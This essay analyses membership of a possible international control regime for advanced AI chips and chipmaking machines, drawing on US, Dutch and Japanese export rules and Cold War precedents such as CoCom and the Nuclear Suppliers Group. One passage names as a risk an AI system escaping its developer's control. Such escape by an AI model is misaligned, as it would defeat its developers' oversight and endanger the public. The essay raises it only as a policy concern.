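# Which countries should belong to an international control regime for advanced AI chips and the machines that make them

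## The hardware and the existing controls

An advanced AI chip is a processor powerful enough to train or run leading artificial intelligence models. The United States and some other countries therefore require licences to export such chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, which perform many simple calculations at once. Developers install thousands of them in data centres, which supply the electricity, cooling and network links they need. Only a few countries can make the chips or the machines used to produce them. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan are among those countries, and since 2022 all three have tightened their export laws, chiefly to keep the most capable hardware from China, though the Dutch and Japanese governments avoid saying so.

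These are national laws, whereas an international control regime would be a standing arrangement, binding or not, through which several states agree on what to control and how. Governments and researchers have proposed one for AI hardware, but they disagree about who should belong to it. Some would admit only the allied countries that produce the hardware. Others would add the countries that buy and host it, and still others would include China or open the regime to every state.

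### Why governments look to hardware

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to move across borders. So is a trained model, because it is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it almost for free. When a developer publishes the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done, no government can recall the copies.

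A chip is a physical object in one place at a time, and its manufacturer knows how many it has produced. A leading chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a company that wants to train a large model must buy or rent thousands of them. Few firms make such chips, and some of the machines used to make them come from even fewer. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that cutting-edge AI chips require, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

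The United States also tried to control AI software. In January 2025 it added the weights of certain advanced models to its control list as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the entry on weights from the list, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Industry and allied governments had objected to the rule as a whole, so the episode is poor evidence that weights cannot be controlled. With that entry gone, export law now applies most heavily to AI hardware.

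Hardware controls also have gaps. Chips are far harder to track through several resales than to count at the factory, and a licence requirement does not affect chips that a buyer already has. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model released in May 2024 on Nvidia A100 chips stockpiled before the first US controls. It trained its better-known R1 model on Nvidia's H800, which, CSIS notes, US law did not restrict until October 2023.

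### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H200, a chip that appears repeatedly in the American rules, illustrates how the hardware is made. Nvidia, a US company, designs the chip but owns no factory. Its engineers use design software because nobody could lay out or check a circuit of 80 billion transistors without it. The software produces a set of patterns, which a manufacturer transfers to photomasks, the plates that serve as stencils for the circuit.

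Fabrication takes place in a plant called a fab, in this case one run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The raw material is a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. It goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Some machines deposit thin layers of material, others etch parts of those layers away, and others measure the result and look for defects. The industry calls these machines, along with those that test and package chips, chipmaking equipment.

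Lithography machines use light to transfer the pattern on the photomask to the wafer, and the shorter the wavelength, the finer the lines they can print. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by placing a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and print the finest features. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing by a "node" in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

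A finished processor would sit idle much of the time without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips, sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Very few firms make it in volume. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base, and server makers mount the packages on boards, which go to the data centre. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 or more times before the chip reaches its final customer.

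| Stage | Countries with leading firms or sites |
|---|---|
| Chip design | United States, China |
| Design software | United States, Germany |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, Japan, Germany (optics and lasers) |
| Other chipmaking equipment | United States, Japan, Netherlands, China |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States |
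| Packaging | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
| Data centres | United States, China, Japan, Malaysia, United Arab Emirates and many others |

### How an export control works

An export control is a national law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The American list, the Commerce Control List, describes each item by its technical properties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, maintains the list and decides on licences.

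The main property for AI chips is "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000. The law can treat the two chips differently by setting a threshold anywhere between these scores.

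A place on the list means that the exporter must apply for a licence, not that exports are banned. The outcome depends heavily on the agency's announced review policy. Officials weigh each application under "case-by-case" review, but under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve, which in practice is close to a ban.

Two further kinds of rule cover transactions that a list of goods would miss. End-user rules apply to named customers. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, institutions and people it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to sell them even items that would otherwise not require one. End-use rules depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. For instance, a supplier can sell an older etching machine without a licence to a Chinese fab that makes simple chips, but needs a licence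 to sell it to one that makes advanced chips. The United States also restricts the services of its own citizens and companies, so an American engineer may need a licence to help a Chinese fab produce advanced chips even if no American goods are involved.

The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to foreign-made goods that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers advanced chips only if the seller also knows, or has reason to know, that the item is going to a listed destination or to a company headquartered in one. A Taiwanese fab that uses American etching machines to make a listed AI chip for a Chinese customer therefore needs a US licence, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States.

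Few other governments have export controls that reach this far. CSIS found no allied country with a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and none that had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip firms as the United States has. The EU and its member states have no end-user lists for exports and must rely on sanctions law instead. Allies can generally add goods to their own control lists. China has been building legal powers closer to the American ones, including authority over re-exports abroad and, since October 2024, its own counterpart to the Entity List. States joining a hardware regime would therefore have very unequal legal powers, and some would have to pass new laws before they could carry out their commitments.

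### The American controls since 2022

The present controls date from 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. BIS said it did so because China could use such chips for military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to the AI chips, because foreign factories make many of them with American tools. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, the equipment controls covered the production of logic chips at the 16-nanometre node or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or storage memory of 128 layers or more. Chinese fabs making less advanced chips could still buy most equipment.

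The effect of the chip controls depended heavily on their exact wording. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it combined high processing performance with links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling to Chinese customers. BIS later judged that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test and added more types of equipment to the controls. To make circumvention harder, it also extended the licence requirement for chips to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

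CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that Chinese firms could buy high-bandwidth memory in very large volumes until the end of 2024, because neither of the first two rounds of controls had restricted it for the country as a whole. The third round, in December 2024, imposed a countrywide restriction and added 140 companies to the Entity List.

It also extended US jurisdiction much further into other countries' equipment industries. BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made equipment that relied on American technology, or on chips that American tools had helped to make. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two new foreign direct product rules for such equipment. Under one of these rules, a seller must treat even a single integrated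 circuit in a machine as a warning sign that US law applies, because American tools are so common in the world's fabs. CSIS concludes that effectively all chips now count as American in origin for this purpose.

The new rules largely exempt equipment exported from a list of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands. The governments of these countries belong to the existing export control regimes and, in BIS's assessment, have the authority to control the key machines themselves. One of the two rules also waives the licence requirement for exporters in any other country that adopts equivalent controls, unless the exporter has a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. In effect, Washington let foreign governments choose between controlling the equipment under their own law and having their firms subject to American law.

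The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers, but the next administration declined to enforce it. A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for customers in China. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has sold for use in the United States or cause delays for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, and in November 2026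 BIS extended its controls to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies remote use of restricted chips.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The October 2022 rules listed 11 types of equipment that then had no foreign substitute. But Dutch and Japanese firms had the skills to develop substitutes and already dominated lithography, so the United States asked both governments to impose similar controls. In January 2023 the three governments reached what some officials preferred to call an "understanding", but they published no text. CSIS, citing people with knowledge of the talks, reports that it included limits on advanced lithography exports to China and a promise to prevent backfilling, in which Dutch or Japanese firms would replace what American firms had stopped selling.

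The Netherlands stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019 and began requiring licences for certain advanced DUV machines on 1 September 2023. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) cites national security and describes the step as country-neutral. The government extended the requirement to more types of DUV machine on 7 September 2024, as announced in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). Since 1 April 2025 it has also covered some measuring and inspection equipment. Trade minister Reinette Klever attributed this extension to growing security risks in the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025). The licence requirement applies to every destination outside the EU, and officials decide each application on its merits.

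Japan's controls cover a wider range of machines. Since 23 July 2023 exporters have needed a licence for 23 types of equipment, including deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection tools as well as lithography, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. These rules too formally apply to all destinations, but exports to China need individual approval from the trade ministry, while 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, qualify for a simpler procedure, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Tighter Semiconductor Export Controls to Take Effect in July* (2023).

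In September 2024 Japan expanded its list of controlled items to include electron microscopes for imaging chips and the technology for making the newest type of transistor, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan updates listed controlled items*. A further amendment took effect on 28 May 2025. According to the consultancy Timewell, it covers masks, materials, design software and integrated circuits with high memory bandwidth, as well as machines.

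The three sets of rules overlap but do not form a common system. Each government writes its own list and issues its own licences, and no public commitment requires the others to follow when one changes its rules. The United States, for example, made its decision on the H200 unilaterally.

### The four existing regimes and the missing fifth

States have coordinated export controls for decades through four regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment, and other goods that could help make a nuclear weapon. The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for producing them. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and their components. The Wassenaar Arrangement has the broadest list, which covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian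 and military uses. The members of each regime agree on a list by consensus, and each government applies it through its own licensing law.

Semiconductor technology falls under Wassenaar, whose list includes EUV machines. Any addition to the list needs the consent of all 42 members, including Russia, so the United States and its partners have worked outside the regimes, and most of the controls introduced since 2022 go beyond the list. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, calls this "plurilateral" coordination, in which a small group of states with closely related interests acts together on a narrow subject. He distinguishes groups with a standing institution, such as the Western committee that coordinated embargoes on the Soviet bloc until 1994, from ad hoc arrangements. The January 2023 understanding is plainly ad hoc. Casey also discusses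 creating a fifth regime, which some policymakers and experts favour because agreement in the existing ones is so hard to reach.

No regime dedicated to AI hardware exists, and knowing which countries are in the supply chain is not enough to decide who should belong to one. Membership depends on the regime's purpose. Including China makes no sense if the aim is to keep advanced chips from it, but a regime meant to have rival powers limit their own use of such chips would achieve little without China. Membership also depends on which outsiders could defeat the controls by selling what members withhold or by passing it on. A state whose participation would be useful may still refuse because the burdens are too great or because others wrote the rules without it.

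## Two purposes: withholding technology from a rival, or limits that rivals share

"Arms control for AI hardware" can mean two different arrangements. In a supplier group, producers agree to withhold technology from states outside the group. For AI hardware, the group would decide which chips and machines its members may sell, and to whom. In a mutual-restraint regime, rivals join and all members limit their own activity. Such a regime might cap the number of advanced chips each member installs, or the computing power anyone may use to train one model, and would need a way to check compliance.

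The term "arms control" causes confusion because it strictly means limits that states accept on their own weapons or dangerous technology, but specialists also use it for export controls. Wolf (2023), in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, lists the objection that a new regime would harm the "arms control efforts" of the existing ones. Those regimes restrict what members sell to others but don't limit what members own. Wolf and CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* both propose supplier groups. Wolf wants a new group of allies with broader aims than the four existing regimes, and the CSIS paper calls for a coalition that would include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel and target China's high-end chip sector.

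### Why the purpose settles the rival's place

A government that wants to keep a rival behind cares about the size of its lead. Wolf quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, as saying in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, where it had previously sought to stay only a couple of generations ahead. A regime with this aim has to exclude the rival. As a member, the rival would see what the others planned to deny it, and under a consensus rule it could veto every addition to the control list.

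A lead over a rival helps less against a danger that any advanced developer could cause, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The accident could happen in the rival's data centre as easily as in a member's. Members would also be reluctant to slow down while the rival carried on. A regime meant to prevent such accidents therefore needs the rival to join and accept limits of its own.

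This second inference assumes that the rival can cause the danger with hardware it makes itself or already has. If the producers could cut the rival off completely, a supplier group would also address the danger from that country, though not the danger from the members' own developers. The case for including China therefore grows stronger as Chinese firms get better at making chips and the machines that make them.

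Three arrangements from the Cold War put the distinction to the test.

| | CoCom | US-Soviet strategic arms treaties | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | United States and its West European allies | United States, Soviet Union | Canada, France, Japan, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States, West Germany |
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | The two parties' own long-range nuclear forces | States that might turn civilian nuclear supplies into weapons |
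| Decision rule | Unanimity | Consent of both parties | Consensus |
| Result | 44 years of controls, with leaks; dissolved in 1994 | Deep cuts with inspections; last treaty expired in 2026 | Guidelines in 1975, no meetings after 1978, revival after 1990 |

### CoCom and the cost of one leak

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was formed in November 1949 and began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists seven original members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Casey also counts Denmark and Norway. West Germany and Canada joined within months, and Japan joined in 1953. The committee never had more than 17 members.

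CoCom had no treaty. Its members kept the embargo lists secret and applied them through their own laws. They argued little over arms and nuclear materials but a great deal over dual-use goods such as computers. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country needed the other members' unanimous consent to an exception, so each member could veto certain exports by the others. Casey notes that no regime has this power today. In return, each government learned what the others were refusing to sell and could worry less that another member was quietly taking the business.

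The members agreed on which countries to target but disagreed about how much to withhold from them. The United States often favoured a near-total embargo, while the Europeans, who traded more with the East, preferred to restrict only goods with a clear military use. According to one estimate in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Although the United States had the strictest national list, by then it was making up to half of the requests for exceptions, partly because its firms led the world in computers.

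CoCom's best-known breach involved firms from two member countries, Japan and Norway. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) reports that a spy ring had told Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation then sought Western machine tools to make quieter propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to supply milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, and Kongsberg, a state-owned firm, supplied the computers to guide them. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes a $17.4 million order for four machines, each weighing over 220 tonnes.

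The firms signed the contracts in 1981. They told their governments that the machines had only two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. No Japanese export inspector questioned the application, and Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Wrubel cites a Pentagon official who expected the United States to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to offset the Soviet gains. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* gives a Pentagon figure of at least $1 billion. US authorities later contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that the company, which had an interest in saying so, claimed the Soviet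 Union already had comparable French equipment.

The case exposed a weakness in CoCom's design. CoCom left enforcement to each government and had no sanctions for members, so the committee's unanimous vote gave no protection once a firm had lied to its own licensing office. A 1951 US law provided for cutting off aid to allies that broke the embargo, but Washington never did so. Not every government followed the rules, either. In 1976 an American company asked to sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, arguing that a French competitor was already doing so. Investigators found that the French had never sought CoCom's approval, but the committee still refused the American request because France would not admit to the sales.

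A leak of this kind matters more with the machines that make AI chips than with the chips themselves, because a smuggled lithography machine can print chips for years if someone can maintain it, while a smuggled batch of chips adds a fixed amount of computing power.

CoCom survived many disputes among its members, but it lost its target when the Soviet Union collapsed. Many allies then saw the committee as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy, and it closed on 31 March 1994.

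### Two rivals under the same treaty

While CoCom was withholding technology from the Soviet Union, the United States was also negotiating with Moscow over both countries' nuclear forces. Talks that began in 1969 produced two agreements in 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, limited the United States to 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to a summary by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. It did not cover bombers or warhead numbers. Rivals can agree to unequal limits if each prefers the deal to no deal.

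Inspections later grew more intrusive. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 by June 1991, with inspectors on site. START I, signed that July, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START, signed in 2010, allowed 18, though each could cover more. START I capped deployed strategic warheads at 6,000 and New START capped them at 1,550, although the two treaties counted warheads differently.

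No other country had to join at first because the United States and the Soviet Union had far more of these weapons than anyone else. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus became parties to START I because the breakup of the Soviet Union left some of its arsenal on their territory, and they remained parties while they returned the weapons to Russia. China stayed outside, which mattered more as its forces grew. In 2018 President Trump cited both China's missiles and Russian violations as reasons for leaving the intermediate-range treaty.

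New START had the same difficulty. According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, Russia refused inspections and suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, and the United States turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits, calling instead for new arms control that includes China. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) links China's reluctance to its smaller arsenal. A state that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind, and China could object to a cap on AI chips for the same reason. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*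 (2026), no negotiations on limits have followed.

### Rivals who withheld technology together

The Nuclear Suppliers Group doesn't fit either pattern neatly. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it, with heavy water from the United States. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, approved small, secret talks among the main exporters of nuclear technology instead of a large public conference. Seven states, including the Soviet Union, met in London in April 1975.

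The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) explains why the Soviet Union was included. It was not yet a large exporter but could become one, it had co-sponsored the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had been careful in its own nuclear dealings. Kissinger's advisers took its participation for granted and worried only that it might dislike being the sole communist state in a group of American allies. They proposed to reassure it that the seven would be the core of a larger group. In 1976 East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined, along with four West European states.

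France was much harder to win over. It had not signed the 1968 treaty, feared that other countries would see the group as a cartel, and did not want to be outvoted. But West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus and leave existing contracts alone. Consensus meant that the group could not adopt "full-scope safeguards" without French agreement. Under these, a buyer would have to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection, not only those it had bought from a member. *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), an archive's summary of a British government file, records that Britain and the Soviet Union jointly drafted such a rule in 1977. Most delegations supported it, but the French did not. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and revived only after the Gulf crisis of 1990 had drawn attention to Iraq's nuclear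 programme. It then adopted full-scope safeguards.

An American ally thus blocked the strictest rule, which the Cold War adversary had helped to write. The superpowers could cooperate on this because neither was trying to restrict the other. Both already had nuclear weapons, and both would lose influence and safety if more countries acquired them. The guidelines limited their exports, at some commercial cost, but not their own arsenals.

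A supplier group must exclude the state whose progress it aims to slow, but it can include any other rival. The United States and China could in principle work together to withhold advanced chips from terrorist groups or from states they both distrust, but they could not both belong to a supplier group meant to keep China behind.

### Whether one regime can serve both purposes

A regime could limit its members and withhold hardware from everyone else. Members would accept caps and inspections, and would sell advanced chips only to states that did the same, which would give outsiders a reason to join. This design makes sense if the main rivals are members. It fails if the other members also want to hold one of those rivals back, because that rival would be accepting inspections from a group that meant to weaken it.

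Some people might accept this and still hope that a supplier group could become something broader. The membership of supplier groups can change a great deal. The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 with seven fairly like-minded states and had 29 members within about ten years. These included Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, all of which the regime had once targeted, according to a study that Casey cites. CoCom's members had been negotiating a successor for a year when the committee closed. Twenty-eight countries agreed on the successor's principles in September 1995, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997), and Russia became a founding member.

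The old members gave up most of CoCom's powers in the process. Wassenaar has no veto over exports, no formal ban on selling what another member has refused to sell, and no list of target countries. In return, Washington secured its demand that new members have national policies against military sales to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. But that bargain concerned exports to third states, and Wassenaar does not limit its members' own forces. Both regimes admitted former targets after relations had improved, and both remained supplier groups. Neither began by holding a rival back and ended by sharing limits with it while the rivalry continued.

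The remaining argument for such a change is about bargaining power. As long as China needs foreign machines, the producers can offer access to them in exchange for limits on its AI development. But refusing to sell gives China a strong reason to build its own industry, and each success leaves the producers with less to offer. Casey reports that the US Defense Department found this effect in the space industry, where strict American controls had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to develop their own industries, although some analysts dispute the finding. If the effect is real for chips, a government that hopes to trade access for restraint should make the offer soon.

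Separate regimes have a better historical record. The United States belonged to CoCom throughout the arms control negotiations of the 1970s and 1980s, and signed the intermediate-range treaty in the same year that the Toshiba sale became public. This worked partly because CoCom restricted computers and machine tools, while the treaties limited missiles and warheads. With AI, a supplier group and a mutual-restraint regime would cover the same chips, so a treaty that allowed China a certain number of advanced chips would conflict with an export rule meant to keep it from having them. Two regimes could still coexist if the supplier group dealt with chipmaking equipment and the treaty with large data centres, but their members would have to agree in advance how many chips each side may have.

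### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Companies mass-produce AI chips for sale, whereas nuclear weapons come from government programmes. New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, most of them too large to hide easily from satellites. One large data centre can hold far more processors than that, each small enough to carry by hand. The treaty's 18 inspections a year could not keep track of chips that private firms buy, rent and resell. Chipmaking machines are a closer match for nuclear arms control, because the most advanced lithography machines are enormous, few in number and all made by one company.

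A harder problem is that chips have civilian uses. A country that scraps a missile loses nothing its hospitals or businesses need, but a limit on AI chips would restrict ordinary commerce and research, so members would lose more by complying and have better excuses for exceeding it. Wolf observes that the older controls on dual-use goods were based on the assumption that officials could usually tell a civilian application from a military one. The 2022 chip controls apply to essentially commercial items, several steps earlier in the supply chain than the goods governments traditionally restricted.

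Civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison than the bomb because reactors, like AI chips, have peaceful uses. Supplier countries sold reactors under safeguards, with international inspectors checking that no nuclear material went missing. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, but a chip can run a hospital's software one day and help design a weapon the next without anything going missing. To detect misuse, an inspector would have to learn something about the computation, which companies and governments would often want to keep secret.

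Chips also go out of date much faster than missiles. The limits in New START remained meaningful for 15 years, and CoCom could revise its lists every three or four years. The United States has rewritten its main chip rules repeatedly since 2022, and Nvidia's B200 scores more than twice as high as the H200 on the measure those rules use. A fixed performance threshold would soon cover ordinary products, and a fixed limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power with every new generation. Developers also learn to get more out of the same hardware. Any regime for chips would need a way to change its rules quickly, and requiring consensus among rivals would slow those changes.

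Rapid ageing does help control in one way, because a hidden stockpile of chips loses much of its value within a few years unless its owner can keep adding to it. A hidden warhead stays dangerous for decades. A member would therefore gain less from cheating once on chips, and would have to keep cheating to stay ahead.

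## Producers that a control cannot do without

A supplier group fails if a country outside it can sell what the members withhold. A mutual-restraint regime can fail in a similar way, because a member that wants to cheat can buy from a producer that never joined. A producer country is indispensable if its refusal to join would defeat the control by itself. This depends on whether, if every other proposed member joined, the country's firms, or firms they could equip, would replace the withheld product, and how soon. A control that needs to last three years can still work if an outsider would take five to develop a substitute.

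A producer with a small market share can still undermine a control. Suppose Chinese buyers want a tenth of the world's supply of some component, and the only producer outside the group has 18% of the market. It could meet all of the Chinese demand by redirecting a little over half of its sales. Firms in member countries would then supply its former customers, making the backfilling easier without breaking any rule.

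The smallest sufficient group is the fewest countries that could keep a product from the target for as long as the control needs to last. This group differs by product. If several countries sell competing versions, all of them have to join, but if they make different parts of one product, a single country may be able to block it by withholding its part.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

ASML makes every EUV machine on the market, so the Netherlands could withhold them on its own. The United States has no rival machine to sell, and its main contribution was to persuade the Dutch. According to CSIS, the first Trump administration reportedly won Dutch agreement to limited controls in 2019 by sharing classified intelligence. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry then concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would increase the chance of a NATO country one day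 facing advanced weapons. Washington also has leverage over ASML because the company builds light sources in California.

Whether the regime needs Germany depends on how long the control must last. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. If Germany stayed outside the regime, China would still not get an EUV machine, because optics alone cannot print chips. But a Chinese firm developing its own machine might save years by buying German components. In March 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that CSIS cites, US officials asked Germany to stop Zeiss from shipping optical components for advanced chip production to China, and the German government was reluctant.

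China has no commercial EUV machine. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reports one analyst's estimate that China is about where ASML was that year. Chipmakers began volume production with ASML's EUV machines in about 2019, so at ASML's pace China would need some fifteen years to reach that point. It may go faster, since its engineers already know that EUV works and which approaches failed.

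### Immersion lithography

A control on immersion machines, the most advanced type of DUV machine, needs Japan as well as the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML has 98.7% of the market, according to an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Nikon of Japan has long been the only other established supplier. Japan matters more than Nikon's tiny share suggests, because Nikon already has a working product and Chinese fabs would have a strong incentive to finance its expansion. Nikon could not replace ASML within a year, but it might do so well before a Chinese newcomer could.

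That newcomer now exists and is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, according to the Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company has delivered its first five immersion machines, and chipmakers are testing them in their factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). A month before the news broke, the AI Futures Project forecast that China would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The five machines on trial make that forecast look less reliable, though they do not refute it.

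The machines can print 28-nanometre features in a single exposure. Immersion machines in general can reach 7 nanometres with repeated exposures, but this takes very precise alignment, which nobody has publicly shown the Chinese machines to have. The headline of James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts the first viable Chinese machine for 7-nanometre work as late as 2038. The supply of parts and materials is also uncertain. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, another Chinese lithography company, claims to buy over 90% of the key components for its wafer-printing machines in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), but the rest could include the parts that are hardest to replace.

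James reports that Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for immersion photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern. Japanese firms dominate that market. If Chinese machines prove good enough, a control on machines alone will stop working no matter which countries belong to the group, and Japan will matter more for its chemicals than for Nikon's machines.

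### High-bandwidth memory

Three firms make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took about 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American, so South Korea and the United States are the smallest group of countries that could make a control work. Without South Korea, the control would fail at once. Without the United States, it would probably fail too, because it would not cover Micron's 18% share.

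According to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. The nearest is CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in late October 2026 the company planned to start producing HBM3E, a type of HBM, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, against around 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT would have to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips to get the same number of good ones. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to a memory shortage in China and to restrictions on equipment imports.

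CXMT's technology is also behind. Samsung began shipping the next generation, HBM4, in February 2026, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026).

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, ships high-bandwidth memory under its own name without saying who produces it, Downing reports. The source could be a stockpile of foreign chips, which would eventually run out, or an undisclosed Chinese factory, which could expand if it can get machines. South Korea and the United States therefore also need the Netherlands and Japan for a lasting control on memory.

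### Fabrication of advanced AI chips

TSMC makes over 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to CSIS, so no control on their fabrication can work without Taiwan. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs, and TSMC itself has a plant in Arizona. A Chinese chip designer that lost access to Taiwan could therefore turn to South Korea or the United States. Adapting its design to another manufacturer's process can take a year or more, but that is still a short delay. The smallest group of countries that could make the control work is Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

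Huawei's history shows how valuable access to TSMC is. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend AI processor in 2019 and stopped serving the company in 2020 to comply with US controls. Huawei's revenue fell by 23% between 2019 and 2021. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in a later Ascend chip. The Wire China reported that TSMC had been making chips for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, which passed them on to Huawei. In January 2025 the United States tightened its rules for contract chipmakers, which many observers saw as a response to the case.

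China already has a partial substitute. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, produces 7-nanometre-class processors for Huawei, but with imported lithography machines. Whether this control lasts therefore also depends on the equipment producers.

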